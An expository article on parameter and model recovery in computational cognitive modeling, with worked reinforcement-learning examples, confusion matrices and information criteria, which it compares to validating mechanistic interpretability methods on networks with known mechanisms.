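# Parameter and model recovery: testing interpretability methods on known mechanisms

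## Two sciences that infer hidden mechanisms

Parameter recovery and model recovery are tests of methods of inference. They are standard practice in computational cognitive science, which explains human and animal behavior with mathematical models of mental processes. Researchers cannot observe these processes directly, so they infer them from behavior. Before trusting an inference method, they simulate data from a model they know completely, analyze the data in the usual way, and check whether the analysis recovers the model or parameter values they used.

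Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, has a similar problem. Researchers report that a network represents a concept or performs a task by a particular sequence of steps, but for networks of practical interest there is no known correct answer to check these claims against. Some researchers therefore build test systems with known mechanisms, such as a network with a deliberately planted mechanism. It is less clear how far success on such a system supports a claim about a real network.

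### Fitting a model to behavior

A computational cognitive model is a set of equations that link what a person has seen and experienced to what the person will probably do next. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, teach the subject with a gambling task. A participant chooses again and again between two slot machines. One pays out on 20 percent of plays and the other on 80 percent, and the participant has to discover which is which. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of such learning, the participant keeps a running value $Q$ for each machine. After each play, the value of the chosen machine moves part of the way toward the reward $r$, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise:

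$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. Another equation, the softmax rule, turns the two values into a probability of choosing machine 1:

$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_1 - Q_2)}}$$

The inverse temperature, $\beta$, sets how closely choices follow the values. When $\beta$ is 0, choices are random, and when it is very high, the model almost always picks the machine with the higher value. Suppose both values start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 5$. The participant plays machine 1 and wins. Machine 1's value rises to 0.3, and the probability of playing it again rises from 0.50 to 0.82.

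Fitting works in the opposite direction. The researcher has the choices and rewards and needs to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The likelihood of a pair of parameter values is the probability that the model, with those values, assigns to the participant's choices. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the pair with the highest likelihood. If the participant above plays machine 1 twice, the likelihood is 0.50 × 0.82 = 0.41 with a learning rate of 0.3 and 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.31 with a learning rate of 0.1, so the two choices favor the higher rate. Two choices provide very little evidence, and Wilson and Collins simulate 1,000. A computer may round the product of a thousand such probabilities to zero, so the software adds their logarithms instead. This sum, the log-likelihood, peaks at the same parameter values.

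A model with a high likelihood can reproduce a participant's choices, but the participant's mind may work differently. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person did, which fits perfectly but explains nothing. Less contrived models have the same problem. A model of pure habit, which repeats recent choices whether or not they were rewarded, can look much like a reward learner once the participant has settled on the better machine.

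Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that psychologists were wrong to treat a close fit as support for a theory. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory would have fitted any plausible outcome. They added that there seem to be no cases of demonstrable progress from a theory supported mainly by good fits. This historical claim is sweeping, but their logical argument doesn't depend on it. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, similarly requires the theory to have survived a test that it might plausibly have failed. Recovery extends this requirement to the analysis. If a fitting procedure returned a learning rate near 0.3 whatever the true value, then an estimate of 0.3 for a real participant would be uninformative,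 however close the fit.

The worry has grown as researchers use large neural networks as stand-ins for human subjects. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), such a network may solve the same task as people while relying on different representations or search strategies. Finding out whether it does requires examining its internal workings.

### Looking inside a neural network

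A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" produce different activations from the same weights. Developers design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

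Reading the weights does not close that gap. Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers can typically see every parameter value, yet are often the first to call for further explanation. Weights interact nonlinearly, and the descriptions people find useful ("this part represents the landmark") rarely correspond to individual weights.

Many interpretability claims describe a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out some behavior. In one much-studied example, a language model is given a short text in which John and Mary visit a store together, and it should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a group of interacting attention heads, components that move information between word positions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains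 that researchers usually claim only that such a group is sufficient for the behavior, not that it is the smallest one.

**Ablation** is the crudest way to look for a circuit. The researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a data set, and checks how the model's output changes. In the "John and Mary" circuit, ablating a key component called a "name mover" head harms the answer less than one might expect, because backup heads that normally do little take over part of its function.

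**Activation patching** replaces activations with those from another input instead of blanking them out. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activations swapped for the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and state a location, so the swap doesn't change those properties and can't locate the components that handle them.

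The direction of the swap affects which components a researcher finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit in which component C responds only if A and B are both active. A researcher who starts from a failing run and restores one component at a time will find only C, since restoring A has no effect while B is still wrong, and vice versa. A researcher who starts from a working run and breaks one component at a time will find all three. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring finds all three and breaking finds only C. The omissions are easy to see in this example because the circuit is known, but in a real network the same search would return a shorter list with no sign that anything was missing.

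**Interchange interventions** use the same swap to test a specific algorithm. (Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two terms as synonyms, but this stricter use deserves its own name.) *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers first and stores their sum at some location. The test runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the contents of that location with those from a second run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. One correct prediction is weak evidence, because the output would also be 12 if the location held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 5 + 6). Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Changing the second run to 4, 5, 9 would be enough to distinguish these two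 hypotheses, since the first predicts 12 and the other predicts 15.

**Probes** are small classifiers that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, for instance whether each word in "The cat meows for dinner" is a noun or a verb. A probe may be accurate even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech, because a flexible enough probe may learn the task by itself. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) discusses this risk at length. The network may also ignore information that a probe can extract. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe successfully extracts information that was designed to play no causal role.

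**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) do not need a list of properties in advance. An SAE is a separate model that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large learned dictionary. For the word "Colosseum", it might return three active latents, which a researcher inspects and labels "landmark", "Italy" and "ancient Rome". These labels are the researcher's interpretation, and other dictionaries could also work. SAEs remain in use. A June 2026 post in *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, calls them a valuable tool. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. These translations can be fluent but wrong, so checking them is, if anything, more important.

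### How far the comparison holds

Set side by side, the two kinds of research have corresponding parts:

| Cognitive modeling | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Participant | Network |
| Behavioral data, such as a series of choices | Activations, along with outputs before and after an intervention |
| Fitting procedure, such as maximum likelihood | Interpretability method, such as patching or training an SAE |
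| Fitted parameter, such as a learning rate of 0.3 | Reported feature, such as a latent labeled "landmark" |
| Candidate model, such as reward learning or habit | Candidate circuit or algorithm |

Others have drawn the comparison more broadly. Zednik proposed that research on explaining AI adopt norms and practices from cognitive science, beginning with vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry it out. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) went further and argued that explanations of AI systems should themselves be cognitive models that can both reproduce behavior and guide interventions. Davies and Khakzar compare the recent interest in networks' internals to psychologists' shift in the 1960s from stimulus and response to mental representation.

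Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticize many studies more sharply for locating a component that affects a behavior without working out what the component does. Neuroscientists learned to be wary of this. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupts song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song was a poor guide to the region's own function. Most of this advice concerns what a good explanation should contain. Recovery is a narrower idea to borrow, since it only checks whether a method returns the right explanation when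 one is available.

The correspondence between the two fields is loose in places, and most of the differences favor the interpretability researcher. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes that it is possible to record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as needed. Researchers can also read the network's weights, change any activation and run the same input again. A cognitive scientist who has a thousand choices from a participant cannot rerun that participant with a different learning rate. The cognitive scientist also has to simulate a person whose learning rate is 0.3, because nobody can build one. An interpretability researcher can write or train a real network around a known circuit, and several benchmarks now consist of such networks.

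Cognitive modelers have their own advantage, which is that their models generate choices when given parameter values. A list of attention heads can't generate data until someone decides how to turn it into a working system. Maximum likelihood also optimizes one stated quantity, whereas the result of a circuit search can depend on the prompts, the type of ablation and the measure of success.

### A microprocessor as a test subject

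A neuroscience study demonstrates that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers know how it works at every level, from transistors to adders to whole instructions. An earlier project had reconstructed its wiring from microscope images, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

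They began with lesions, the equivalent of ablation. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and some games happened to need a particular transistor before the first frame while others did not. Someone following the usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly conclude that the 186 included "Donkey Kong transistors".

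Other methods also gave misleading results. The switching rates of some transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neurons in visual areas track features of an image, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined has a direct role in brightness. Granger causality, a statistical technique which treats one signal as influencing another if the first helps predict the second, correctly found that the registers (small internal memories) influence the accumulator, where results collect. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction, and in *Donkey Kong* it falsely found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components correctly identified the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip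 processes information.

Without the engineers' knowledge of the chip, the true and false findings would have looked alike. This is the main argument for testing methods on a known system, and it holds even if chips don't resemble brains. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the two differ greatly and that one should generalize with care, but they point out that the chip should have been easier to study because it is deterministic, has a few thousand parts and contains only one type of transistor. They also call their own use of the methods naïve and suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of booting a game.

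The study has a limitation as a test of methods that matters for interpretability. Jonas and Kording judged the results against their own sense of a satisfying understanding, and few of the methods could have produced the right answer. No setting of the compression technique returns "this is an adder", for example. Jonas and Kording remark that anyone who had known to expect adders could have looked for them. A cognitive modeler who simulates a learning rate of 0.3 has a clearer test, because the fitting procedure can return exactly that number and the error is the difference between the fitted and simulated values.

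## Parameter recovery in cognitive modeling

Parameter recovery is simple to do, but its results are easy to misread. Published tests have shown that common experiments can barely measure some parameters.

### Three plays by hand

A computer can simulate the gambler from the earlier example, who has a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.3 and an inverse temperature $\beta$ of 5. For each play, the computer draws one random number to choose a machine and another to decide whether it pays out. If the first play is again a win on machine 1, that machine's value becomes 0.3 and its probability of being chosen next becomes 0.82.

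On the second play the computer chooses machine 1 again and wins nothing. The value moves 30 percent of the way back toward 0:

$$Q_1 = 0.3 + 0.3\,(0 - 0.3) = 0.21$$

The probability of choosing machine 1 falls to $1/(1+e^{-5 \times 0.21})$, or 0.74. On the third play, the random number selects machine 2, which pays out. Machine 2's value rises from 0 to 0.3, above machine 1's 0.21, so the probability of choosing machine 1 drops to 0.39.

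The simulation continues like this for as many plays as the real experiment has. The fitting procedure then estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the choices and rewards alone, just as it would from a person's data.

### From one simulated player to a thousand

Wilson and Collins tested the Rescorla-Wagner model this way. For each simulated player they drew $\alpha$ evenly from the range 0 to 1 and $\beta$ from an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare. They simulated 1,000 plays, fitted both parameters by maximum likelihood, and repeated the process 1,000 times with new values. Then they plotted fitted values against true ones. With perfect recovery, every point would lie on the diagonal. (Tests of sparse autoencoders on planted features follow much the same steps.)

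A weak correlation, or estimates that are consistently too high or too low, means that either the experiment provides too little information or the code has a bug. Wilson and Collins say that in their experience a bug is fairly likely.

Their plot showed fairly good agreement, but both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were recovered less well when $\beta$ was below 1 or above 10. The softmax rule explains why. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the player chooses almost at random, so the choices contain very little information about how the machines' values changed. Very high values of $\beta$ are hard to tell apart. If the machines' values have settled at 0.2 and 0.8, a player with a $\beta$ of 10 picks the worse machine about once in 400 plays, and a player with a $\beta$ of 20 about once in 160,000. Over 1,000 plays, the second player would look just like one with a $\beta$ of 50.

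Whether poor recovery at some parameter values matters depends on the values that real participants have. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers who have fitted their data to simulate the range of values they obtained. Those who haven't can use the range from earlier studies of the same model, and for a new model they should simulate as wide a range as possible. Simulating only the values that recover well would not show whether the real estimates are reliable if they fall outside that range.

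*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) found that the learning rate recovered properly only for values between 0.1 and 0.3, and only with low to medium decision noise. When the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimate barely changed with the true value and depended mostly on the noise. Two groups of fast learners that differed only in decision noise could therefore appear to learn at different rates.

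### What a correlation leaves out

Researchers often summarize the plot with the correlation coefficient $r$ between true and fitted values. Wilson and Collins recommend showing the plot as well, because $r$ does not measure bias. Suppose four players have learning rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the procedure returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The correlation is 1, yet every estimate is 0.2 too high. The correlation would also be 1 if the procedure returned 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, which shrinks the differences between players to a fifth of their true size. Reporting the typical size of the errors, in the parameter's own units, would reveal both problems.

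A low correlation can mislead too, because the correlation depends on the spread of the true values as well as on the accuracy of the method. *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models* (Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues, 2025) reports a large recovery study of models of quick two-way decisions, such as whether a string of letters is a word. One of the correlations was −0.09, but the true values in that condition all lay between 0.005 and 0.05, so there was hardly any variation for the estimates to track.

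A single recovery correlation can also average over regions of the parameter space where recovery is good and regions where it is poor. In *A computational signature of self-other mergence in Borderline Personality Disorder*, two parameters that describe how beliefs about oneself and another person influence each other recovered with correlations of only 0.63 and 0.53. Among the quarter of simulations with the least choice noise, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.82. These higher values apply to the real participants only if they chose about as consistently as the simulated ones in that quarter.

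### Parameters that trade off

Wilson and Collins also suggest correlating the fitted parameters with each other. If the researcher drew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independently but the fitted values are correlated, the fitting procedure is trading one off against the other.

The three plays above show how this happens. After the first win, machine 1 has a value of $\alpha$ and machine 2 has a value of 0, so the probability of choosing machine 1 depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$. A player who learns half as fast but follows the values twice as closely is indistinguishable at that point, and later plays separate the two only slowly:

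| Probability of choosing machine 1 | $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 5$ | $\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before any play | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After machine 1 wins | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| After machine 1 then loses | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| After machine 2 then wins | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With enough plays, these small differences add up, though some models contain trade-offs that no amount of data can resolve. With too few plays, a researcher may find that fast learners in a real sample choose more randomly, and mistake this side effect of the fitting for a fact about people. Wilson and Collins suggest rewriting the model with different parameters or changing the experiment, and reporting the trade-off if neither helps.

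Lüken and colleagues found a severe trade-off in the diffusion decision model, probably the best-known account of such choices. The model assumes that noisy evidence drifts up or down until it reaches one of two thresholds, which triggers the response. The drift rate is how quickly evidence builds up, and the distance between the thresholds reflects how cautious the person is. Lüken and colleagues drew the true parameter values from distributions fitted to 17 published experiments, and varied how often the simulated participants made mistakes.

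With 150 trials and a 15 percent error rate, the correlation between true and fitted values was 0.82 for the drift rate and 0.85 for the threshold distance. With a 1 percent error rate, the correlations fell to 0.50 and 0.55, and the estimates were too high. When someone makes almost no errors, the parameters have to be estimated from response times alone. Raising the drift rate and moving the thresholds apart together leaves response times almost unchanged, so many pairs of values fit about equally well. The true and fitted ratios of the two parameters still had a correlation of 0.94.

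A linear ballistic accumulator, in which each response has its own accumulator and the first to reach its threshold wins, generally did worse. Lüken and colleagues recommend tasks with error rates of 15 to 35 percent when there are few trials, and 5 to 35 percent when there are many. Researchers who use easy tasks may not reach these rates, and some published applications of these models have extremely low error rates. For the diffusion model, it also helped to ask for speed on some trials and accuracy on others, and to assume that only the thresholds changed between them.

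### Bad data or a bad search

Even when the data are good enough, a fit can also go wrong because the software misses the best parameter values. Most fitting programs start from a guess and adjust it until no small change raises the likelihood. If the likelihood has several peaks, the program may stop at a lower one. Wilson and Collins show such a likelihood surface for a model that combines reward learning with working memory. They recommend starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result, adding starting points until the result stops improving. With simulated data, the researcher can also calculate the likelihood of the true values. If it is higher than the likelihood of the fitted values, the search has failed to find the maximum.

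When parameter recovery is poor, it can be hard to tell whether the fitting procedure or the model is at fault, as the history of the leaky competing accumulator shows. In this model, evidence for each option leaks away over time, and the options inhibit one another. Its likelihood has no formula, so researchers have to fit it using many simulations. *Parameter recovery for the Leaky Competing Accumulator model* (2017) concluded that its parameters were "extremely difficult" to recover, partly for this reason and partly because the rates of accumulation, leakage and inhibition trade off against one another. The paper recommended a particular sampling algorithm, very large amounts of data and tighter limits on the parameters.

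Two years later, Mestdagh, Verdonck and colleagues (2019), in *Prepaid parameter estimation without likelihoods*, simulated the model once across its whole range of parameter values and stored summaries of the results, so that fitting a new data set mostly meant finding the closest matches. With 1,200 trials, a typical number for decision experiments, recovery was much better than in the 2017 study, and they found no evidence that the two-option model was fundamentally unidentifiable. They still needed more trials for really good recovery, and the comparison isn't exact because the earlier study had tested a version with three options. But the earlier fitting method was probably part of the problem. A failed recovery test shows that a combination of model, experiment and software doesn't work, and it takes further work to find out which is at fault.

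Simpler software can recover parameters better than more elaborate software. *How to use the diffusion model* (2009) compared three programs for fitting the diffusion model to simulated data. EZ, which fits a simplified version of the model, was the best at recovering differences between individuals. EZ and DMAT both recovered the effects of experimental conditions better than the third program, fast-dm.

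### A preference for the left-hand machine

The tests so far fit the same model that produced the data. Wilson and Collins also show what happens when the fitted model leaves something out, even something of no interest to the researcher. They gave their simulated players a side bias $B$, a fixed bonus to the value of whichever machine is on the left:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta\,(Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{left}} - B)}}$$

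Each player faced ten pairs of machines for 50 plays per pair, with the better machine sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Wilson and Collins fitted the choices once with the ordinary model and once with a model that included the bias. Including the bias greatly improved recovery of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature.

Suppose a player has a $\beta$ of 5 and a bias of 0.3 toward the machine on the left, and has learned that the machines are worth 0.2 and 0.8. When the worse machine is on the left, the player chooses it 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an unbiased player. The ordinary model has to lower $\beta$ to 2.5 to fit that many poor choices. When the better machine is on the left, the player chooses it 99 percent of the time, which implies a $\beta$ of 7.5. No single value fits both cases, so the model treats a consistent habit as noise,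 which also distorts its estimate of the learning rate.

A standard recovery test of the ordinary model would not have detected this, because its simulated players would have had no side bias either.

### Differences between groups

Many researchers fit these models to compare groups, such as people with schizophrenia and healthy controls. Wilson and Collins point out that recovery can serve as a power analysis, an estimate of how likely an experiment is to detect a real difference. The researcher simulates two groups whose average learning rates differ by a plausible amount, fits the model to each simulated participant's data and runs the planned statistical test. If the test detects the difference in 160 of 200 simulated experiments, the estimated power is 80 percent. A power calculation that treats the fitted learning rates as exact would leave out the error that fitting adds.

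Biased estimates can also exaggerate a difference, which is a separate concern from power. Lüken and colleagues split their simulated data sets into two groups and found that the fitted difference in drift rates was much too large at low error rates, though they call this analysis crude.

Simulating data without the effect is therefore useful too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) examined how far ahead people plan. Its main measure recovered well, with rank correlations of 0.90 on a pedestrian task and 0.72 to 0.84 on a highway task. The researchers also checked a link between anxiety and how much a person's planning depth varies with the situation. Data simulated from the fitted model gave a correlation of −0.17, and a comparison simulation gave −0.24. The researchers concluded that the overall distribution of planning depths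 could produce a correlation of this size by itself.

### Seven parameters from sixty choices

Researchers often want to measure more than two things at once. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people weigh their own gains against a stranger's. In each game, a participant chose between two allocations of points to themselves and a stranger. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how much a participant values an allocation, and ran a recovery test on the best formula for each number of parameters from one to nine. Each test simulated 73 participants playing 60 games each, the same numbers as in the real experiment.

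The average correlation fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.67 with four and 0.44 with nine. The decline wasn't steady (0.45 with six parameters, 0.63 with seven) because each formula contains a different mix of parameters, and some are easier to recover than others. The seven-parameter formula fitted the real choices best. Its weights on one's own payoff and on the stranger's recovered well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.86. The correlation was 0.60 for guilt, the dislike of being ahead, and only 0.39 and 0.37 for two exponents that describe whether large payoffs count for more or less than their size suggests.

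Even the good figures may overstate how well the parameters can be recovered for real participants. Stanley and colleagues drew the true values evenly from the whole permitted range, which was −1 to 1 for the weight on the stranger's payoff. Real participants' fitted weights were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and a narrower spread tends to lower the correlation between true and recovered values.

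A follow-up test used the 73 participants' fitted values as the true ones, so that the parameters covered the real range. This time the test checked whether the group averages were right. The average guilt parameter was almost unbiased, while the averages for the two weak exponents were off by about a third of a standard deviation. An average can be accurate even when the individual estimates are poor, because errors that vary randomly from person to person tend to cancel out. The paper's finding that guilt outweighs envy on average is therefore better supported than its report that 68 percent of participants had a higher guilt parameter than envy parameter, which relies on comparing two noisy estimates for each person.

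Better questions can improve parameter recovery as much as simpler models can. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* tested models of how people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Recovery was much stronger with one published set of questions than with another. With the better set, the simplest models had recovery correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, but three of the more complicated ones still had at least one parameter with a correlation below 0.1.

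### Why success is a best case

Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a best case. It shows that the fitting procedure works if the model is true, but the process that generates a real person's choices is almost certainly more complicated than any available model. Deciding which of several models is closest requires a different test, model recovery.

When the fitted model is wrong, its estimates only sometimes track the true parameters. The 2009 comparison of diffusion-model software included data generated by two other models. The diffusion model's estimates correlated well with the corresponding true parameters when the data came from the leaky competing accumulator. For data from the linear ballistic accumulator, the parameters did not correspond one to one, so a researcher could not have interpreted an estimated drift rate as the equivalent quantity in the true model.

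Researchers don't know the true parameter values behind real data, so they sometimes check whether a fitted parameter correlates with something they can measure separately. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading. The model describes how students learn and forget, and its parameters can be recovered exactly when the researcher designs the inputs for that purpose. When the model was fitted to records from the learning platform Junyi, its forgetting rates for 39 topics had a correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty, which looked like good evidence that it had measured forgetting.

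Further checks ruled that out. The correlation did not depend on the order of events, and an older, simpler model produced nearly the same correlation. It fell to 0.49 when the researchers compared the fitted rates with a direct measure of forgetting instead of difficulty. It was still 0.50 when they removed the real timestamps, even though a model can hardly measure forgetting without information about elapsed time.

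A better safeguard is to design a task in which the quantity of interest can be measured without a model. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* describes an estimation task that lets researchers calculate a learning rate directly from individual trials. Researchers have more reason to trust the model if its fitted learning rates match the directly calculated ones, and the pattern of any disagreement can suggest what the model is missing.

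## Model recovery and the confusion matrix

Researchers often fit several models to the same choices and report which one did best. Model recovery tests this comparison. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits all the models to every data set, and counts how often the model that produced the data does best.

### Choosing a winner

The obvious way to compare models is by log-likelihood, with each model at its best-fitting parameter values. But a model with more parameters will almost always score higher on the data used to fit it, because it can adapt to accidents in that particular set of choices. Testing predictions on choices left out of the fit avoids this problem, though there may be too little data for that, or each choice may depend on the ones before it. Many researchers instead charge each model a penalty for its parameters. One of the simplest methods is the Bayesian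 information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of choices, and $\hat{L}$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC.

With 1,000 choices, $\ln n$ is 6.9, so each parameter adds 6.9 to the BIC. Suppose a two-parameter model reaches a log-likelihood of −420 and a four-parameter model reaches −415. Their BICs are 853.8 and 857.6, so BIC selects the simpler model despite its worse fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds only 2 per parameter, however many choices there are. The AICs are 844 and 838, so AIC selects the four-parameter model.

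According to Wilson and Collins, each penalty is correct under different assumptions, which may not hold for the models being compared. Researchers can test a penalty directly on simulated data, because they know which model the comparison should select.

### Five gamblers

Wilson and Collins compared five models of the slot-machine task, including the reward learner and the creature of habit from earlier sections and a model that combines the two.

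| Model | How it chooses | Parameters | BIC penalty for 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Presses buttons at random, perhaps favoring one | 1 | 6.9 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Usually repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that didn't | 1 | 6.9 |
| Reward learner | Follows the learned values of the machines | 2 | 13.8 |
| Habit | Repeats recent choices, whether or not they paid | 2 | 13.8 |
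| Combined | Follows both learned values and habit | 4 | 27.6 |

They simulated 100 players from each model, drawing new parameter values each time, and fitted all five models to every player's choices. The results form a confusion matrix with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that could be selected as the best. If recovery were perfect, every entry on the diagonal would be 100 percent and the rest would be zero.

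The random model won every time it had generated the data. The combined model won only 30 percent of the time when it had generated the data, and the reward, habit and combined models were hard to tell apart. Yet a win for the combined model is trustworthy and a win for the random model is not, although the diagonal alone might suggest the opposite.

### What a win means

The confusion matrix gives the probability of each winner when the source is known. With a real participant, the researcher knows the winner and wants the probability of each source. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

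$$P(\text{source } i \mid \text{winner } j) = \frac{P(\text{winner } j \mid \text{source } i)\;P(\text{source } i)}{\sum_k P(\text{winner } j \mid \text{source } k)\;P(\text{source } k)}$$

If all five models are equally likely beforehand, the prior probabilities cancel, and the calculation is to divide each entry in the confusion matrix by its column total. Wilson and Collins call the result the inversion matrix.

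When the random model wins, it is the true source only 54 percent of the time, which implies that it won for about 185 of the 500 simulated players: all 100 that it generated and about 85 generated by other models. The combined model is the true source 97 percent of the time when it wins, but it won for only about 31 players, 30 of which it had generated. BIC penalizes the combined model's extra parameters so heavily that it rarely wins unless the data strongly support it. The random model has a smaller penalty, so it also wins for players whose learning or habits show too weakly in the data to justify the extra parameters.

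The 54 percent also depends on treating the five models as equally common. Suppose only 5 percent of real participants press buttons at random, and the other four models share the rest equally. Only about 20 percent of the participants assigned to the random model would then be pressing at random. One reason to include a random model is to identify and exclude inattentive participants, but in this example about four in five of the people excluded would have been playing properly.

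### Less noise, better recovery

In a second round of simulations, Wilson and Collins added 1 to every inverse temperature, which made the simulated players follow their values and habits more closely. The models became much easier to identify, and most of the weight in the confusion matrix moved onto the diagonal.

A reward learner differs from someone pressing buttons at random because it responds to the last reward, but this response is very hard to see when its choices are noisy. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.3 values two machines at 0.2 and 0.8, tries the worse one and wins. Its estimate for that machine rises to 0.44. If its choices are noisy, with an inverse temperature of 0.2, the chance that it picks the same machine next rises by only about 1 percentage point, from 47 to 48 percent. With an inverse temperature of 1.2, the chance rises by about 7 points.

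A researcher could therefore make a comparison look reliable by simulating unusually consistent players. As with parameter recovery, Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the range of parameter values found in the real data. If the matrix still has large off-diagonal entries, the cause may be a bug, too little data or the wrong penalty. They suggest trying another criterion, such as AIC.

### A model inside another model

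Recovery is especially difficult when one model is a special case of another. For example, setting a parameter of the larger model to zero may turn it into the smaller one. The larger model can then always fit at least as well, so the comparison can favor the smaller model only through the penalty for complexity.

Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*. In this task, people choose between two options, move to one of two further pairs of options, and choose again for a possible reward. Four of their models used active inference, a theory in which people choose actions both to get outcomes they prefer and to learn about their surroundings. In the full model, four parameters controlled how beliefs change: a learning rate, one parameter for surprising outcomes, one for options the person has just chosen, and one for options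 left unchosen. Three smaller models each set one of the last three parameters to zero. A fifth model used reinforcement learning.

An earlier study could not distinguish the active inference models using choices alone. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues hoped that adding response times, through a diffusion decision model, would help. Parameter recovery improved greatly, and the three parameters that distinguish the models now had correlations above 0.9 between true and recovered values. Model recovery remained poor, so good parameter recovery evidently does not guarantee it. The comparison often selected one of two smaller models for data that the full model had generated.

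For the 23 human participants, the result depended on the choice of penalty. BIC favored the same two smaller models, with an estimated 44 and 35 percent of people best described by them, respectively. AIC favored the full model, with an estimated 70 percent. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues chose the full model because it had often been mistaken for the other two in the simulations.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. A win for a smaller model is poor evidence against the full one, but the smaller models also win on data simulated from them. A better reason is that AIC recovered the full model somewhat more often in the simulations. However, with 23 simulated data sets per model, a recovery rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. They also repeated their later analyses with the two smaller models. The broader comparison, between active inference and reinforcement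 learning, was more secure. Both criteria favored active inference for about 90 percent of participants, and the simulations had recovered the reinforcement learning model every time.

### Cross-fitting

BIC and AIC measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, but two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, used three models of forgetting that illustrate this. Each gives the probability of recalling something after a time $t$:

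$$(1+t)^{-a} \qquad (b+t)^{-a} \qquad (1+bt)^{-a}$$

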